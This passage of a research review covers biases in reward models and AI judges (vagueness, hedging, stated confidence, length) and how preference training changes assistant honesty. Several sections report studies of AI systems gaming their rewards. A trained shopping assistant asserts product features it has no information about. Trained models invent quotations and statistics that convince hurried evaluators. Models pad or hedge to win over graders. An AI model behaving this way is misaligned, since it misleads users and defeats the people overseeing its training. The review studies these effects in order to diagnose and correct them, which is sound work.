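| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.8 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.1 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |
| Agreement with the user | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |

Only the first two changes in disagreement are clearly different from zero. For lists and agreement, the reward models hadn't favored either feature more than people did, so training against it could only overcorrect. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed.

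The counterexamples show that reward models can easily learn to mark down vague answers like these, but not where the original preference came from. GPT-4o wrote the counterexamples from the same instruction that produced the vague answers in the test, so the reward models may have learned to recognize GPT-4o's overviews rather than low specificity in general.

### Detail that only sounds precise

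Another test suggests that too much detail can also mislead graders. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) took pairs of answers in which people had preferred one. Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote the worse answer to sound more concrete, with figures and technical terms, and the better one to sound less so. In the paper's example, the false claim that 0.11 is larger than 0.9 becomes the claim that it is "0.20 greater". A separate set of pairs varied assertiveness in the same way. A stronger Gemini model then checked the pairs, and the researchers kept only those in which the preferred answer was still better.

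The table shows how often graders who had originally picked the better answer switched to the worse one.

| Grader | Worse answer made assertive | Worse answer made concrete |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.9% | 1.7% |
| o4-mini | 10.3% | 5.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.3% | 45.5% |
| Prometheus 7B v2.0, a model fine-tuned for judging | 68.4% | 68.6% |
| Skywork V2 Llama 8B, a reward model | 6.3% | 7.9% |
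| Skywork v0.2 Llama 8B, its predecessor | 21.6% | 18.3% |

Stronger judges and newer reward models do much better, and some of their remaining changes in verdict may be noise from the rewriting. Across all the features Hongli Zhou and colleagues tested on it, Skywork V2 Llama 8B went from right to wrong 288 times and from wrong to right 243 times, a difference that chance could explain. The general-purpose judges in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and the ones developers use now probably make fewer of these mistakes.

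Skywork v0.2 Llama 8B, which switched to a worse answer with spurious detail in nearly a fifth of cases, is also one of the four reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested. As a group, those four tended to favor broad overviews. One possible explanation is that both rewrites make an answer seem to contain more, since an overview mentions more topics and a concrete answer has more figures. A reward model that favored apparent content would score both higher, even if it had no preference for vague or specific answers.

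### Hedged answers

The evidence on hedges is more consistent. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, of which four were close to the state of the art. They began by writing down how a reward model that can do the task ought to rank four answers:

$$r(\text{right, plain}) \ge r(\text{right, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, plain})$$

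The questions came from four benchmarks covering common sense, mathematics and general knowledge. Each answer had a plain version, which began "The answer is", and a hedged version, which began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". Hedging should slightly lower the reward for a right answer and raise it for a wrong one.

All five reward models got the last comparison backward, scoring plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. They also picked the right answer less often when it was hedged and the wrong one was plain, with accuracy falling by 22.6% on average. The preference for plain wording held for these complete answers, as it had for the bare openings in the trivia study.

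Fein and colleagues also found a way to reduce it without retraining. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, $\mathbf{h}$, before reducing it to a score. The researchers averaged these lists over hedged answers and over plain ones, took the difference as the direction $\mathbf{p}$ that represents hedging (scaled to length 1), and subtracted each answer's component along it:

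$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\,(\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the component completely. After its removal, every reward model favored plain wording on questions where it had ranked the answers correctly, and hedged wording where it had ranked them wrongly. Average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. The reward models evidently contained some information about which questions they were likely to get wrong, but a general bias against hedges had obscured it. The study didn't train an assistant on the repaired scores, so it doesn't show how much the assistant's own hedging would change.

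### How vague content and plain wording can both win

A reward model can both favor broad overviews and penalize hedges, because it gives the whole answer a single score that either property can affect. Skywork v0.2 Llama 8B probably does both. It belongs to the group that favored overviews, and it switched to the worse answer in 21.6% of cases when that answer sounded more assertive.

A hedged answer also expresses doubt more openly than a broad one. "I'm not sure" states the doubt outright, while "It opened in the early twentieth century" at most implies it. In the Rational Speech Acts model, a listener can infer that the speaker doesn't know the year, but only by considering the more precise answer the speaker could have given. A reward model usually scores one answer at a time, with no "1923" next to it for comparison, so it may penalize stated doubt and miss implied doubt. This explanation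 is a conjecture, but it fits the results, and such scoring would push an assistant toward the plain, vague answer in the museum table.

None of these studies varied both specificity and hedging in the same answers. A direct test would give graders all four museum answers, with both right and wrong years, and keep everything else fixed. It would also show whether a reward model that can't distinguish a right year from a wrong one scores answers with either year above the vague answer.

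### Judging correctness and judging quality

Whether a grader should mark down a hedge depends on the task. When checking against a reference answer of 1923, a grader should treat "I think it opened in 1923" and "It opened in 1923" as equally correct. When judging which answer is better overall, the grader can reasonably consider the hedge, since a reader may not want one on a right answer but may appreciate one on a wrong answer.

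*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested AI judges on both kinds of task, using a benchmark called EMBER. The benchmark used the hedges and certainty markers that *Relying on the Unreliable* had found most often in models' answers. In the reference task, the judge saw a question and a reference answer, and marked another answer as correct or incorrect. In the comparison task, it chose between a correct and an incorrect response to an instruction, with no reference. The table gives the judges' accuracy before and after the researchers hedged the correct answer. They left the incorrect answer in the comparison task plain.

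| Judge | With a reference | Choosing between two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% → 47.8% | 77.0% → 46.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% → 91.8% | 88.5% → 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% → 77.4% | 77.3% → 58.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% → 88.5% | 92.9% → 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% → 73.7% | 93.3% → 88.3% |

The smallest judge rejected more than half of the correct answers once they contained a hedge, even though it had been given the right answer. It also caught more of the wrong answers, 87.2% instead of 46.8%, but only because it marked more answers incorrect overall. The larger model of the same family lost only 3 points. Having a reference answer made most judges somewhat less sensitive to hedges, but GPT-4o did worse with one than without. Some of the hedges may explain this, because an answer that opens with "I cannot provide a definitive answer" sounds like a refusal, and a strict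 judge might treat it as one.

Certainty markers lowered accuracy less than hedges did. The smallest judge's accuracy on correct answers fell from 95.0% to 90.1% with certainty markers, so this judge favored plain statements most, then statements with certainty markers, then hedged ones. The older reward model in the trivia study ranked them in the same order.

Wording had almost no effect on people who had a reference answer. Three groups of three people checked the same 100 answers, with one group seeing plain versions, one certain and one hedged. Their accuracy was 87.3%, 87.3% and 87.0%, respectively, though they agreed with each other slightly less about the hedged answers. This is consistent with the preference for plain answers in human training data, because those raters were choosing the better answer and usually had no reference. People apparently pay little attention to wording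 when they have the right answer in front of them, but rely on it in part when they don't.

The bias was large enough to reverse a ranking of models. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o beat the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo in 58.6% of comparisons, but in only 22.8% after hedges were added to GPT-4o's answers. These judges are now several generations old, so the results are better evidence that hedges can mislead a judge than of how often they mislead current ones.

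A developer can also tell the judge how to treat hedges. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a five-point honesty scale that gives the lowest score to a confident, entirely wrong answer. A wrong but hedged answer gets 2, and "I don't know" gets 3. The instructions count an answer with no hedge as confident, as readers did in the trivia game. But the scale works only if the judge can tell which answers are wrong.

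A judge that checks claims closely can even encourage too much hedging. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a method for training models to caption images, in which a judge compares the individual claims in captions. A model can game such a judge by hedging everything, so the method penalizes hedges beyond an allowance, which is larger for longer captions. Each extra hedge multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five reduce it to 61% of its value. This is similar to the invented checking example, in which hedging is rewarded once graders catch enough errors.

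### Stated confidence scores

Reward models are also biased toward answers that state high confidence as a number. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to answers in RewardBench. When two copies of an answer differed only in this line, the reward models scored the copy with high confidence (7 to 10) higher than the one with low confidence (0 to 3). This held both for answers that graders had preferred and for those they had rejected. When the better answer had low confidence and the worse one had high confidence, the reward models scored the worse one higher much more often than without these lines.

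One remedy is to retrain the reward model. Leng and colleagues made four versions of each pair, with high or low confidence on the preferred and the rejected answer, and minimized

$$-\log\sigma\big(R(y_c,\text{high})-R(y_c,\text{low})\big)-\log\sigma\big(R(y_r,\text{low})-R(y_r,\text{high})\big)$$

where $y_c$ is the answer that graders chose and $y_r$ the one they rejected. Afterward, high confidence raises the score of a good answer and lowers the score of a bad one.

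The other remedy leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence line, gets a reward $r$ for the bare answer, and compares this with a running average $\bar r$ of recent rewards:

$$r_{\text{new}} = r + 2\,(r-\bar r)(s-0.5)$$

Here $s$ is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. If the running average is 1, an answer with a reward of 2 ends up with 2.8 when the assistant states 90% confidence and 1.4 when it states 20%. An answer with a reward of 0 ends up with −0.8 at 90% and 0.6 at 20%.

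Both remedies usually improved calibration with little effect on accuracy. For Llama 3 8B on a commonsense test, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.17 after standard RLHF, 0.12 with the retrained reward model and 0.05 with the adjusted rewards. On grade-school mathematics without written working, the gap was still 0.80 with the adjusted rewards, because the model got only about 10% of the answers right while its stated confidence remained high.

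Because the adjustment is linear in $s$, an assistant does best by claiming 100% confidence when it expects an above-average reward and zero when it expects a below-average one. The formula doesn't reward saying 70% when the chance of being right is 70%. Both remedies also use approval in place of truth, since neither requires knowing which answers are correct. If graders chose a fluent wrong date over a right one, the retrained reward model would learn to reward confidence in the wrong date.

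Fein and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with the labels "low", "medium" and "high". For each question, they took the answer that the reward model had ranked first and recorded which label earned it the highest reward and whether it was right. If the reward model were well calibrated, the two would be highly correlated. The table shows the results as they subtracted more of the direction that represents stated confidence.

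| Reward model | No correction | $\alpha=0.5$ | $\alpha=1$ | $\alpha=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 Qwen 8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Skywork V2 Llama 8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |

The same correction doubled the correlation for one reward model and removed most of it for the other, the Llama model. The Llama model's response to stated confidence already contained useful information about which answers were right, and a full correction removed that information along with the bias.

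### Learning to reward hedges

A small amount of new data can change how a reward model responds to hedges. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, found this by accident while studying how reward models learn to prefer harmful advice. For comparison, they took Skywork V2 Llama 8B, which had already learned from 26 million pairs, and trained it on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers, with the politer answer in each pair marked as preferred. The politer answers happened to contain 37% more hedging words. On a separate set of 799 pairs, the correlation between the difference in hedges within a pair and the difference in reward rose from 0.07 before this training to 0.26 after it.

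The rise can't be attributed to the hedges alone, because the polite answers were also 29% longer, and 41% of them contained an exclamation mark, while none of the others did. They also tended to be less specific. In one example, a user asks about headaches that come on every afternoon at work. The rejected answer suggests caffeine withdrawal or eye strain, while the preferred one offers sympathy and recommends water and breaks but names no cause. A developer who used such pairs to make an assistant kinder could also teach it to hedge more and be less specific.

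Different measures of hedging may explain why the correlation before training was 0.07 even though Fein and colleagues found that this same reward model penalized hedges. They tested an opening admission of doubt in a one-sentence answer, while Puri and Prakash counted hedging words throughout long answers, where phrases such as "in many cases" are a normal part of careful advice. A reward model may penalize "I'm not entirely sure" but barely change its score for "usually".

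## Whether longer answers say more

Early preference training made assistants noticeably wordier. The added words might contain more specific claims, or they might just repeat and pad a single claim. A word count can't distinguish the two, and neither can a grader's rating, because graders may like both.

### Counting claims

One way to tell detail from padding is to count the distinct claims that a reader could check, ignoring repetition and statements too loose to be wrong. If an answer has $N$ such claims in $W$ words, its density per hundred words is

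$$D = \frac{100\,N}{W}$$

Here are two invented answers to the question of when the museum opened, each 40 words long. The first is mostly padding:

> The museum has a long and fascinating history. It opened in 1923, and in the years since its opening in 1923 it has come to mean a great deal to many people, both in the town and much further away.

The second is mostly detail:

The museum opened in 1923 in a former grain store on Mill Street. Its founder, a schoolteacher named Ada Cole, gave it 200 fossils. The town council took it over in 1951 and added a second floor ten years later.

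| Answer | Words | Distinct claims | Claims per hundred words |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It opened in 1923" | 4 | 1 | 25 |
| Padded | 40 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Detailed | 40 | 8 | 20 |

Both the total number of claims in an answer and the number per word matter, because claims per word alone would favor very short answers and the total alone would favor very long ones. If training makes answers 50% longer, they contain more claims unless the number per word falls by at least a third.

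The measure doesn't replace a specificity score, because it counts "the early twentieth century" and "1923" as one claim each. It also doesn't account for whether the claims are true or whether the user wanted them. The user asked only for the opening year, and seven of the eight claims in the detailed answer don't address it.

### How much early training gained from length

For *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained a small Llama model with RLHF on three preference datasets. WebGPT has general questions with human judgements, Stack has technical questions with upvotes, and RLCD has conversations with machine-generated preferences. Lengths are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

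| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after RLHF | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, normal reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

For the second row, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers by length into 20-token bands and compared rewards before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, answers from before and after training rarely fell in the same band, so the 2% is a rough estimate. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, the share was 15%. Stack's figure may be high partly because the starting model's answers were already close to the length limit.

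The last row comes from replacing the reward model with a formula that measured only how close an answer was to a target length. Training with this formula did about as well as normal RLHF, although the judges were AI models that may have favored longer answers.

Length can't be the whole explanation, though. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% and 52% of comparisons, even though those answers were longer than the ones from length-only training. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model discourages repetition, so the model has to fill the space with description. When they removed the penalty, the win rates for length-only training fell to 53% and 51%. If they are right, some of the added text had content, but win rates don't measure how many claims that text contained.

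The reward models had turned a slight preference for longer answers into a strong one. In the WebGPT data, raters chose the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, yet among answers to the same prompt, the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned little from most pairs and were most confident on a small set in which the longer answer was usually preferred.

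AI judges also favored length more than people did. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) compared the choices GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 made between pairs of conversations with the choices people made. People tended to prefer the longer one too. The judges mostly agreed with people who chose the longer answer but often disagreed with those who chose the shorter one. On a measure of this gap, where zero means no bias, GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428.

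### Correcting leaderboards for length

The same bias affected the rankings that developers used to compare assistants. AlpacaEval is an automatic test in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked the baseline model to answer briefly or in detail. Its brief answers had a win rate of 22.9% against its ordinary answers, and its detailed answers had a win rate of 64.3%.

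They corrected for this by modeling each comparison as

$$P(\text{model wins}) = \sigma\!\left(a + \phi \tanh\frac{\Delta}{s} + b_x\right)$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the two answers, $s$ is the typical size of such differences, $a$ is the model's general advantage and $b_x$ adjusts for the instruction. After fitting the formula, they set $\Delta$ to zero, which estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. The brief and detailed versions then scored 41.9% and 51.6%.

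The correction moved a June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote fairly short answers, up 20 places, and moved two open models trained on preferences down 8 places each. It also raised the ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

Length correction can also reward answers for being too short. When Dubois and colleagues cut most of a GPT-4 model's answers to a few characters, its win rate rose from 3.7% without the correction to 25.9% with an early version of it. A safeguard reduced this to 12.2%. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the estimate can also go wrong for a model that doesn't produce both long and short answers.

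Chatbot Arena introduced a similar correction in August 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry model behind the rankings. Length had a larger effect than formatting. After the correction, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Li and colleagues warn that length may go along with real quality, for example when an answer explains its reasoning, and their correction can't separate the two.

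More recent votes still favor longer answers. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the competing answer won 20% of comparisons, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Controlling for length moved Gemini 2.5 Flash from 5th to 10th place. But users also favored answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may take a wait as a sign of thoroughness, or that a factor missing from the analysis explains the pattern. A missing factor could also explain the preference for longer answers, since users may have been voting for the extra content rather than the length itself.

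### Newer reward models and wordy solutions

Content is easier to hold fixed in mathematics, because a solution can become wordier while its final answer stays correct. Fein and colleagues took correct solutions to grade-school problems, averaging 171 words, and incorrect ones, averaging 184. They then used a language model to expand the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

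| Reward model | Correct solution concise | Correct solution wordy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, an older model | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork V2 Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork V2 Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork V2 Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

The older model probably scored 83.7% by choosing the longer solution, since it did no better than chance when the solutions were of similar length. It would probably have chosen a long wrong solution as readily. The four newer models have the opposite bias. Their average accuracy falls from about 80% to 66%, which means they often choose a wrong solution over a correct but long one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove the old preference for length.

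The expanded solutions were written under instructions to explain each step more fully as well as to use more words, so the newer models may be penalizing detail, padding or both.

The reversal also doesn't hold everywhere. Across the varied prompts of RewardBench 2, longer answers still got higher scores, with correlations between length and score of 0.27 to 0.47 for the newer models and 0.61 for the older one. Some of this may arise because certain prompts call for long answers that also score well. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 answers to the same prompt, the correlations for the newer models ranged only from −0.06 to +0.13. Current reward models therefore have no common bias toward length, and can give lower scores to wordy solutions in mathematics while still slightly favoring longer answers elsewhere.

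Preference training doesn't always lengthen answers. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) compares a dozen methods on a set of difficult prompts. A model trained only on example answers averaged 1,254 tokens. DPO reduced this to 921 while raising the win rate against an early GPT-4 from 9.9% to 38.5%. Two other methods increased the average to over 1,500 tokens. For a model that had already had preference training, further DPO shortened answers from 580 to 533 tokens.

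### Writing more when unsure

Models may also write more because they don't know the answer. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, gave 14 models questions with reference answers of no more than three tokens and told them to be as concise as possible. They counted any reply of more than three tokens as verbose. GPT-4o gave verbose replies to half of the questions about books and films.

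Zhang and colleagues scored replies by recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appeared in the reply. Verbose replies scored about 12 points lower on average than concise ones, even though longer replies have more chances to include the right words. On questions about research papers, verbose replies scored 42% and concise ones 63%. Uncertainty rose with reply length in the four models they tested for it.

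Some of the extra words made replies less specific. When asked for the size of a dataset with 3,029 entries, one model replied, "It is very large." When asked what costumes some teenagers had to wear, another listed a pig, a donkey and a rabbit, when the answer was bunny costumes. That list should count as one claim rather than three, because its items are alternatives. Similarly, "1921, 1923 or 1926" is a single claim about the museum, and it is less specific than "1923".

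Zhang and colleagues suggest how this happens. A model writes one token at a time, and when no token is clearly the most likely to start the answer, it may begin with something safe, such as words from the question, and then have to write more to finish the sentence.

Harder questions might cause both the errors and the extra words, so verbosity itself may not make a reply wrong. In one exception to the pattern, Claude 3 Haiku's verbose replies scored 58% on a dataset where its concise ones scored 49%. The study didn't compare models before and after preference training, so it can't show whether graders taught them to be verbose. Graders who like length would at least have encouraged it, since padding contains no claims they could mark as wrong.

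### Counting claims after training

At least some of the length that training adds consists of claims, some of them false. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) observed in *FLAME* that standard training often leads models to state more false facts, and they argue that this is partly because rewards favor longer and more detailed answers. If the added length were only padding, it would not increase the number of false facts.

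Rewarding accuracy can produce the opposite problem. Suppose the assistant is 95% sure of five claims in the detailed museum answer and 60% sure of the other three. On average, 82% of the claims are true. If it drops the three doubtful ones, the figure rises to 95%, but the reader loses an average of 1.8 true claims. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes a similar effect in DPO training. More factual answers tend to be shorter because they leave out false statements, so a model trained to prefer them learns to write much shorter answers. To limit this, the researchers used only pairs of answers whose lengths differed by no more than about 10%.

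*Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) reports the number of claims alongside the share that are true, because short answers can inflate that share. Balancing the lengths of the training answers increased the number of claims. Simply favoring short or long answers made the models less accurate.

### What a length penalty removes

A length penalty lowers the scores of the padded and detailed museum answers by the same amount, because both have 40 words. Whether training preserves the detail depends on how much higher the reward model scores claims than padding.

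Suppose a reward model adds 0.02 points for each word beyond the four in "It opened in 1923" and 0.05 for each extra claim. The padded answer then scores 0.72 points higher than that four-word answer, and the detailed answer scores 1.07 points higher.

| Penalty per extra word | Short | Padded | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.72 | 1.07 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 0.025 | 0 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
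| 0.03 | 0 | −0.36 | −0.01 |

A penalty between 0.02 and just under 0.03 removes the gain from padding but still rewards detail. Anything higher gives the four-word answer the best score of the three. If each claim added only 0.01 points, detail would stop raising the score at a penalty of about 0.022, so the penalty would have to be almost exactly right. The same penalty would also have to suit every prompt, but Saito and colleagues found that GPT-4's preference for length varied between questions.

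Singhal and colleagues tried a penalty of this kind in three settings. In two, training failed to raise the reward. In the third, answers fell from 94 to 72 tokens but won only 44% of comparisons with answers from normal RLHF. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling language models, describes a similar outcome with DPO. Correcting for length shortened answers without improving overall performance, and the developers warn that the correction may penalize the long answers that complex tasks need.

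Changing the data sometimes worked better. Singhal and colleagues balanced the preference pairs so that longer answers no longer won more often. On Stack, the assistant trained with the balanced pairs averaged 148 tokens instead of 257 and won 57% of comparisons with the one trained on the original pairs. But on WebGPT, balancing also removed most of the reward model's ability to predict raters' choices. Its agreement with them fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, when guessing would give 50%.

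A length penalty can also affect how specific and certain an answer is, even when the number of claims stays the same. An answer with a vague date or a hedge takes a few more words than "It opened in 1923", so a penalty would slightly favor the exact year, whether or not the assistant knows it.

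## Hedging and assertion before and after preference training

A grader's preferences suggest which way training will push an assistant, but not how far or which behaviors will change. Several groups have therefore compared models before and after preference training, and their results seem contradictory. One model began to claim that products had features it had no information about, while another began to hedge in almost every answer.

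### A shopping assistant that stops admitting ignorance

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested an assistant in a simulated online shop. The shopper sees three products with their prices and needs a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, but can find out about it only by asking the assistant. The assistant also has a list of eight features for each product, with some marked "not specified".

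The assistants were Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, two small open models that the same group had trained for *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, simulated the shopper during that training. It compared pairs of conversations and chose the one with the better service, without seeing the feature lists or being told whether the product it bought had the feature. The researchers trained each assistant on 10,000 of these choices, and they call the method RLHF because the simulated shopper stands in for a human.

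The test used three versions of each of 1,200 shopping scenarios. The versions differed only in whether the assistant's list showed the cheapest product as having the feature, lacking it or "not specified". The test varied the cheapest product because the shopper would most like to hear that it was suitable. An AI judge then classified what the assistant told the shopper about the feature. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B before and after training.

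| The assistant's list | Said the feature was present | Said it was absent | Said it was unspecified or uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 3.7% → 1.2% | 8.8% → 1.0% |
| Absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 61.9% → 25.8% | 26.3% → 6.3% |
| Not specified | 20.9% → 84.5% | 16.8% → 5.8% | 62.3% → 9.7% |

Before preference training, the assistant usually answered that it had no information about an unspecified feature. Afterward it did so less than a tenth of the time, and usually told the shopper that the product had the feature. Llama 2 7B changed in the same way, and its unsupported claims rose from 22.3% to 79.1%. The answers became both more specific and more certain, since "it has 8K" rules out the possibility that the product lacks 8K, which "the resolution isn't specified" leaves open.

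According to the formula for the RLHF optimum, if the shopper's approval didn't depend on the truth, training should multiply the odds of a "yes" by about the same factor whatever the assistant's list contains. Going by the table, the odds rose by a factor of 21 when the list didn't specify the feature and 16 when it showed that the feature was absent. The researchers emphasize that the increase was larger for unspecified features. The difference is statistically clear, but it is small compared with the increase in both cases.

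The assistant might also have become confused about the products. To test this, the researchers asked it separately whether it believed that a product had the feature, and compared its beliefs with its claims:

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the assistant gives to "yes" when asked for its belief, $y$ is 1 if it told the shopper "yes" and 0 if it told the shopper "no", and $r$ is the correlation between the two. They call BI the Bullshit Index, after Frankfurt's term. It is 0 when claims follow beliefs perfectly and 1 when they are unrelated. (It is also 0 for a consistent liar, so the sign of the correlation has to be checked too.)

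The index rose by 0.285 after training. The researchers conclude that the assistant had mainly stopped reporting what it believed, rather than lost track of the truth. If so, its wording became overconfident while its internal estimates stayed much the same, as in the invented checking example. The measure of belief is rough, though, because the belief question allowed only "yes" or "no", which is a poor fit for a feature the assistant knows nothing about.

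### More hedging words and more unsupported claims

The researchers also had OpenAI's o3-mini look for four misleading habits in the assistants' answers. The table shows how much more common each became after training, probably in percentage points. The last two columns come from other kinds of conversation, on which the assistant had no further training.

| Habit | Shopping | 100 other assistant roles | Political questions |
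|---|---|---|---|
| Paltering: true statements that mislead by omission | +57.8 | +7.9 | +4.1 |
| Unverified claims: assertions without evidence | +55.6 | +9.4 | +4.2 |
| Empty rhetoric: fluent language with no substance | +39.8 | +9.4 | +6.1 |
| Weasel words: evasive wording such as "might", "some" or "experts believe" | +26.8 | +9.9 | +9.8 |

Weasel words, which avoid commitment, and unverified claims, which commit without evidence, both increased after preference training. Some published examples show how the two can occur in the same answer. In one, a shopper needs a television with HDR, a display feature, but the list of three sets doesn't include this information for any of them. Before training, the assistant recommended one set but added that it wasn't certain about HDR and that the shopper should check the product page. After training, it described two of the sets as "likely" to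 have HDR and suggested that they "might" meet the requirement.

Both answers contain hedges, but the earlier one made clear to the shopper that the information was missing, while the later one made a purchase sound reasonable. Counting only hedging words could miss this change. In another example, the hedges disappeared, and the trained assistant claimed that all three microwaves had a quick-start button, although the list didn't specify one for one of the models.

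The "weasel words" category also mixes hedges like "might" with words like "some" that make a claim less specific, so the rise of 26.8 doesn't show how much each kind increased.

People found weasel words hard to identify. The researchers recruited 1,200 participants to look for the four habits in 30 AI answers, with ten people judging each answer for each habit. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the participants' agreement was 0.03 for weasel words and 0.18 for unverified claims. The AI judge matched the majority verdict on weasel words 83% of the time, but its agreement was only 0.21 after correction for chance. For unverified claims, it matched the majority 90% of the time, and the corrected agreement was 0.80.

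In a follow-up, 300 people read the judge's reasoning before giving their own verdicts on weasel words, and 90% of their individual verdicts agreed with the judge. The researchers acknowledge that the reasoning probably influenced these verdicts. The increase in unverified claims is therefore much better supported than the increase in weasel words. The table of claims about features is stronger evidence than the evidence for either increase, because the researchers had set the contents of the list and the judge only had to identify what the assistant had claimed.

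Weasel words also seem to have done shoppers less harm than paltering or unverified claims. The researchers scored each purchase from −1 (a product without the required feature) to 1 (the cheapest suitable product), with 0 for buying nothing. Before training, weasel words were associated with a score 0.15 lower, holding the other habits constant. After training, they made no clear difference. The drop associated with paltering nearly doubled, from 0.49 to 0.89, while the drop associated with unverified claims stayed above 0.5.

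Real shoppers had similar trouble in a study for *RLHS*, in which 100 people used a version of Llama 3 8B that the researchers had trained on the simulated shopper's choices. They rated it 3.74 out of 5 before they learned whether their purchase met the requirement and 2.65 afterward. They regretted 64% of their purchases. The researchers had trained this version with DPO, so the problem isn't specific to reinforcement learning.

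### Wrong answers that convince people

Unlike the shopper, who couldn't check anything, the evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) could check the answers but had little time. In one task, a model answered a question about a passage by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. Evaluators had three minutes to consult the passage. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people can read in that time. In the other task, the model wrote a short program, and evaluators had ten minutes to test it.

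Thirty-five of the evaluators had experience in reading and question-answering, and were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. The other ten were students with Python experience. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts. The models had 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments and the other to votes from Chatbot Arena. For programs, the reward depended on whether the program passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

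| | Reading, reward from similar arguments | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in evaluators' approval, in points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models' accuracy barely changed. After training with the first reward model, evaluators did worse than chance at choosing between the two options. They were as careful as before, using the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

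Evaluators' comments suggest why they accepted more wrong answers after training. Both versions of the model made up evidence, but the trained version's inventions were more convincing. On a question about redirecting money to open-access journals, the untrained model gave a loose argument about publishers having more to invest. The trained model defended the same wrong option with invented quotations full of names, years and sums of money, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The trained model's arguments were also more consistent, whereas the untrained model sometimes switched from one option to the other partway through.

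Invented statistics are specific, so this is some evidence that RLHF can encourage specific falsehoods. But Wen and colleagues didn't count the specific claims in each answer, and the model had to choose an option, so it couldn't answer vaguely or decline.

By contrast, training on correctness itself made the models more accurate, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the problem came from the imperfect reward, not from reinforcement learning as such.

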